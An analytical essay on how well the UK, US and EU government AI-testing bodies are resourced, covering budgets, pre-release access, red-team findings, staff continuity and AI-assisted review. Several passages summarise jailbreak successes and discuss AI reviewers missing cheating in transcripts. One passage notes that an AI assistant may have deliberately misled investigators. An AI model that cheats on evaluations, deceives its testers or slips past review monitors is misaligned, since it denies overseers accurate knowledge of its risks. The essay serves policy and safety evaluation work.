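Comparable figures for the US centre and the EU AI Office are hard to find. The US centre's budget limits how many people it can employ. If each person costs $250,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing or contracts. The centre can also use specialists whom other agencies pay. The EU AI Office enforces a law as well as testing models, so even a reliable staff total wouldn't show how many people there can run an evaluation.

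Company safety teams are just as hard to count, because the same engineers may build a model and test it. Spending on particular tasks is easier to compare. OpenAI used more than 700,000 chip-hours to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. If those chips rent for $1.50 an hour, this one search cost about $1 million, or a tenth of the US centre's annual funding. In six months, even the non-profit METR raised commitments of about seven times the centre's annual funding.

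### Whether an institute needs to match a company's size

Checking a claim usually takes less work than producing the thing it describes. A company that says its safeguard is secure has to defend against every attack, but a tester needs only one successful attack to disprove the claim. Groups much smaller than a company's safety team have found such attacks. The New York Times describes four people at the UK institute who got a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax, with the help of a program that sent it thousands of prompts. It also mentions academics in Italy who used poetry to get bomb-related instructions from a model.

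An institute can leave some testing to the company, then review the company's tests, repeat a few of them and look most closely at the results that seem too good. It doesn't need staff to train or sell models, and methods developed for one company's model often work on another's.

This argument works for finding a fault, but much less well for showing that a model has no serious faults or lacks a dangerous ability. To support such a claim, a tester has to cover many tasks and push the model hard on each. The cost depends on what the model can do, and is no lower for a small institute. In July 2026, the UK institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

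AISI estimates that an agent needs billions of tokens for a task that would take a person a week. By a rough calculation, a test with 50 such tasks, ten attempts at each and a billion tokens per attempt would use 500 billion tokens, which would cost $1 million at $2 per million tokens. Ten of these tests a year would use up the US centre's $10 million, leaving nothing for staff. Companies sometimes give testers free computing, as OpenAI did for METR, but then the size of the test depends on how much the company gives.

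The argument also assumes that the institute can see what it is checking. Companies now use AI to help build their next models, often long before they release anything. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, explains that AI agents write code, repair research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set priorities and judge results. An outside team that gets each model for a few days before release would learn little about how the company uses AI in its research.

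A small institute can check specific claims and find faults that a company missed. It can't do everything needed to show that a model is safe, and more staff would help only if they also had computing power, time and access.

### Access and time

In April 2026 the UK institute was the only government body outside the US with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing. The New York Times reports that the institute released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. By late September the institute was being left out.

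Anthropic made its next version, Mythos 5.1, available only to some American organisations, and did not give it to the institute. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats this as the institute's second setback in a month.

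The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". But in April the UK institute had Mythos within days of the announcement, which is hard to reconcile with the official's account. The policy may have started later, or officials may have applied it unevenly.

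On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The institute probably went without access for longer, because Anthropic had already held back Mythos 5.1.

The institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a seventeen-day interruption could take up all its time for testing a model before release and leave it working on one the public already had.

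The reversal lets American companies share models with the institute without displeasing the administration, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). It does not give the institute a right to any model. The administration had already been deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026). The institute now needs the White House's goodwill as well as a company's.

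The US centre is better placed to get new models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House chose not to publish its testing framework, so outsiders can't easily tell how much time the centre has with them. Companies take part voluntarily, so the 30 days envisaged in the June order aren't guaranteed. A centre with $10 million may also be unable to make full use of 30 days.

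The EU has the strongest formal position, with a legal right to request access to models and a norm of 20 business days to evaluate them, but it still needs people who can do the evaluations in that time.

Accounts differ on how much the UK institute sees when it has access. AISI tells applicants that its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", but The New York Times reports that its researchers aren't told how the top models are trained. Both could be partly true if companies discuss their methods in general terms but withhold the details. Evaluators need those details to work out whether a model could have seen the test questions in training.

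### Faults found

The UK's AI Security Institute has a good record of finding faults. It reports finding weaknesses in every system whose safeguards it has tested. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, citing its parent department's annual report for the year to March 2026 (DSIT, 2026). The minister responsible for AI told Parliament that the institute had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

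All these claims come from the institute or its department, and "dozens" could include anything from a minor loophole to a universal jailbreak. Changes that companies made are better evidence, because a company has no reason to fix a fault that doesn't exist. OpenAI fixed the flaws that the US centre found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, and repeatedly strengthened its biological safeguards in 2025 as testers broke them. Xander Davies, who leads the UK red team, told The New York Times that companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back.

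Evaluators can confirm a fix only by testing it. In the case of GPT-5.5, a fault was found and OpenAI responded, but the UK institute could not verify the final safeguards, so it is not known whether the fault was fixed.

When a red team breaks every system it tests, the result reflects both the team's skill and the weakness of the companies' safeguards, and a count of successes can't separate the two. If the count falls next year, the safeguards may have improved or the institute may have lost its best attackers. The number of expert hours needed for each success is more informative, provided the same people do the work.

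A better estimate would compare what two teams find independently. Say the institute finds 30 faults in a model, an outside team finds 20, and ten are on both lists. The institute found half of the outside team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults that this kind of testing can reveal. That implies about 60 in total:

30 × 20 / 10 = 60

The two teams found 40 different faults, so about 20 would remain undiscovered. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The method works only if the teams search independently. If both try the obvious attacks first, their lists will overlap more than independent searches would, and the estimate of the total will be too low. Also, with only 20 faults to compare, the institute's true share of the faults could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

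Institutes could do this without publishing dangerous details, since only the totals and the overlap need to be public. They would have to agree on what counts as one fault, and the severity scale that Anthropic and its partners are drafting could help.

The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that evaluation results feed into day-to-day work with companies, security agencies and other countries. Some of the institute's most useful findings are therefore probably secret. Outsiders who judge the institute by its publications will miss these findings and cannot check how many there are.

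### Continuity

The US centre has had very little continuity in its leadership. In April 2026 the Commerce Department dropped the centre's new director within days. The next one, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the centre still had no permanent leader, and the head of NIST, its parent body, was also acting as its director.

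The centre's place in government has also become unclear. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would answer to two officials there, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office had asked companies to withhold models from the UK. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

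People disagree about whether this will weaken the centre. ABC News reports that critics fear findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others think being close to the president could bring more attention and money. Both could happen, since a centre with a larger budget and direct access to the White House might run more tests but publish fewer of the results.

The centre already seems to publish less. In August, Congress began asking why it had stopped releasing reports on how safely some systems performed. The centre still publishes some research, such as DualChem, so the Associated Press's statement that it has stopped is too broad, but the reports other evaluators most need are assessments of leading models. Publishing less also makes it harder for new staff to learn why a predecessor designed a test in a certain way, since a published report is often the best record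 of that.

The UK institute has been steadier, but its leadership has changed a good deal. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), then director, wrote that he had joined only a few months earlier. He was interim director by May 2026, and Henry de Zoete had the job by September. Jade Leung, who helped set up the institute, gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons. She remains vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At least two senior scientists have also left.

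An institute loses more testing capacity when experienced testers leave than when a director does, because each new tester takes time to become useful. If testers stay for two years and spend the first six months learning, training takes up a quarter of their time. If they stay for four years, the share falls to an eighth. Keeping testers for four years instead of two would therefore add about as much working capacity as hiring 17% more of them, without any new salaries.

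The calculation leaves out how experienced staff help their colleagues. They remember which risks the institute accepted and why, and they should notice when an old decision no longer makes sense. Even a fairly stable organisation can forget to do this, as the UK institute did in July 2026 when it failed to revisit its decision to allow open internet access in cyber tests.

### When a model knows more than its testers

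Some people think leading models already exceed the expertise of their evaluators, a deeper problem that the four measures miss. If a model is better at chemistry than the chemist who marks its answers, hiring a second chemist may not help.

In one sense, government evaluators probably can't keep pace with the models they test. No evaluator knows as much about as many subjects as a leading model does, and models are now faster than people at some of the tasks in the tests. The New York Times reports that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in much less than the 20 hours a skilled person would usually take.

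But the evaluators could measure that without being better hackers than the model, because they only had to build the network and record whether the attack succeeded. Similarly, a tester can run code to see whether it works, or have a computer check a proof, without being able to write either. The tester's expertise is mainly in designing the task and noticing when the model has cheated.

The claim is much more worrying when answers are hard to check. Testing whether a new laboratory protocol works might take weeks of experiments, some of them too dangerous to do. An expert then has to judge the protocol by reading it. If the model knows more than the expert, the expert could mistake a correct protocol for a flawed one and underestimate how dangerous the model is, or mistake a flawed protocol for a correct one and overestimate the danger.

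An institute can reduce the problem by asking several experts to mark the same answer separately, testing the parts of a protocol that are safe to carry out, or giving a model hard questions whose answers are known only from unpublished experiments. All of these need more specialists and more time, so the problem is a reason to hire good experts and have them spend more of their time on questions with checkable answers.

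The claim is weaker when applied to evaluators in general, because a virologist, a security engineer and a statistician working together know far more than any one of them. They can also use AI models.

### Using AI to test AI

The number of staff may matter less if evaluators can hand much of their work to AI. Both institutes already use models to search for attacks and read transcripts, and the savings can be large.

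Suppose an institute has 100,000 transcripts, of which 300 (0.3%) contain successful cheating. An AI reviewer that catches 90% of the cheating and wrongly flags 1% of the honest transcripts would flag 270 real cases and 997 honest ones. Staff would then have 1,267 transcripts to read instead of 100,000, which a handful of people could finish in a few weeks.

The reviewer would also miss 30 cases of cheating among the 98,733 transcripts it passed, and these would be very hard to find by sampling. Someone who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have about a 74% chance of finding none. The institute would do better to plant transcripts with known cheating and count how many the reviewer catches. That takes a person who can invent convincing examples of cheating that the reviewer hasn't seen before.

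AI reviewers can therefore replace a lot of reading. They are a poor substitute for the person who decides what to look for, because their mistakes are systematic. A reviewer that comes from the same company as the tested model, or learned from similar data, may have the same blind spots. METR's investigators at OpenAI could not rule out that their AI assistant had deliberately misled them.

An institute that relies on AI models to help with testing becomes more dependent on access to the companies' models. The best tool for reviewing a new model may be another new model, and the UK institute would have been short of both during the 17 days without access in September and October. It can run open-weight models on its own computers, which keeps its test questions away from the companies, but those models are usually some months behind the leading ones.

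Companies can also use AI to speed up their research and produce models faster, so an institute has to test them faster to keep pace. The AI Security Institute warns that such speed-ups could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and develop safeguards. If AI doubles the speed of both research and testing, the institute is no further ahead, and work that AI can't speed up, such as weeks-long laboratory trials with human volunteers and security clearances that also take weeks, will take up a growing share of its time.

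The institute's directors, De Zoete and Burnikell, made a similar point in writing to the Prime Minister on 29 November 2026. They said that companies are using AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is accelerating development. They "remain highly uncertain" but believe that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". Andy Burnham read these passages to a parliamentary committee the next day, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

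The warning covers everyone's ability to oversee AI, including the companies', so it isn't an admission that the institute has fallen behind. It is also a prediction by people who say they are unsure. But it comes from the government body with the most staff and probably the most experience of testing these models, and its directors would be unlikely to write in those terms if they thought their present resources were enough.

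### More money, legal powers or a national laboratory

Money is the easiest remedy to supply and would help the US centre most. On $10 million a year, the centre can't pay for many long tests or many people to interpret them. ABC News reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that wants customers to trust its models benefits from a credible government tester, so its support is no reason for suspicion unless it also gets to choose the tests.

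More money takes time to build capacity, however, because new staff need clearances and experienced colleagues to learn from. A centre without a permanent director will also struggle to attract staff. It would probably gain more at first from computing and outside contracts than from trying to double its staff in a year. The UK institute already has a reasonable budget, and its trouble in September was unrelated to money.

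Legal powers of access would address that problem more directly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the UK would need legislation to compel companies to share their models. A useful law would have to specify how many days testers get and whether they can retrain the model. Otherwise, a company could comply by providing an ordinary user account the evening before release.

Even a good British law might not have worked in September, because the obstacle was the American government. If the British government told an American company to hand over a model and the American government told it not to, the company would probably obey the American government and delay its British release. The threat of losing British customers for a while gives the UK some influence, but much less than the US or the EU has. A law would be more useful against a company that just found testing inconvenient. The UK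 needs an agreement with another government to protect itself from that government's interference, such as a promise that British and American testers will get each model at the same time.

One of the four principles in Burnham's statement to the committee is independent verification, with experts who check how well developers manage risks and who might be embedded in the companies. Someone who works inside a company every day could see how it uses a model long before release, which a few days of testing can't reveal. But embedded experts could also come to share the company's view of its own safety, and the company could restrict what they say. Liam Byrne, the MP who questioned Burnham, complained in the Byrne transcript that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Embedded experts would need a right to report to the government without the company's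 approval, and a limit on how long they stay.

A national laboratory is the most ambitious remedy. It would be a permanent public body with secure buildings, its own supercomputers and long-term funding, much like the Energy Department laboratories that lend specialists to the US centre. It could keep experts for their whole careers and do classified and unclassified work on one site. A director's resignation would also do less damage to an organisation of thousands of people than to one of 40.

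A new laboratory would help most with continuity and with tests that need unusual equipment, such as work with dangerous chemicals. But it would take years to build and wouldn't give the government access to any company's newest model. Training a comparable model would cost the government far more than testing the companies' models, and it would learn little about the faults in those models. For the US, a cheaper first step would be to give the existing laboratories a fixed number of staff and days for AI evaluation, so that the centre no longer had to ask them for favours.

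Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK institute should rely less on early access. It could help build a British industry of AI testers and study neglected problems, such as how to identify and trace the actions of AI agents. They add that the institute must avoid overstretching its technical staff. This is a sensible way to prepare for losing access again, but it would not replace the institute's work before a release, because outside firms and research programmes cannot warn ministers about a model they have not seen.

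For the UK, the most urgent of these remedies seems to be an agreement with the US on access, followed by a law that covers companies that refuse. The US centre needs a permanent director first, and then a budget several times larger, because without leadership the money could easily be spent on the wrong things.

### Twice the staff and no early access

If an institute doubled its staff but lost early access in the same year, its scores on the four measures would differ widely. Suppose it had previously assigned ten testers to each new model for five working days before release.

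| | Before | Twice the staff, no early access | Same staff, longer access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers per model | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Working days before release | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Tester-days before release | 50 | 0 | 200 |

The institute looks twice as strong when measured by staff and money, but it can no longer test models before release because it gets no days of access to them beforehand.

An institute that could no longer test models before release could still find more faults than it used to. Twenty testers without a deadline can examine a released model thoroughly, and they might well find more than ten testers did in a week. But the company would be repairing the faults while people were already using the model, and the institute might have to get past safety filters that companies used to switch off for it. A yearly total would not show this difference unless it counted faults found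 before release separately from those found afterwards.

Continuity would suffer as well, because half the staff would be new and the experienced half would have to train the newcomers. Some of the best researchers joined to work on models nobody else could see, and they might leave.

The institute could still do valuable work, such as running uplift studies, testing open-weight models and developing better methods. This work benefits from more people and doesn't depend on a company's release date. But the institute would have become a research organisation that no longer kept pace with the companies in the task most governments care about.

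The last column of the table shows an institute that keeps the same staff but gets the 20 business days in the EU code. It has four times as many tester-days for each model, at almost no cost to the government. But a team that tested a dozen models a year for 20 days each would spend 240 days on testing, which is more than most people work in a year. It would have no time left to build new tests, so the institute would need the extra staff.
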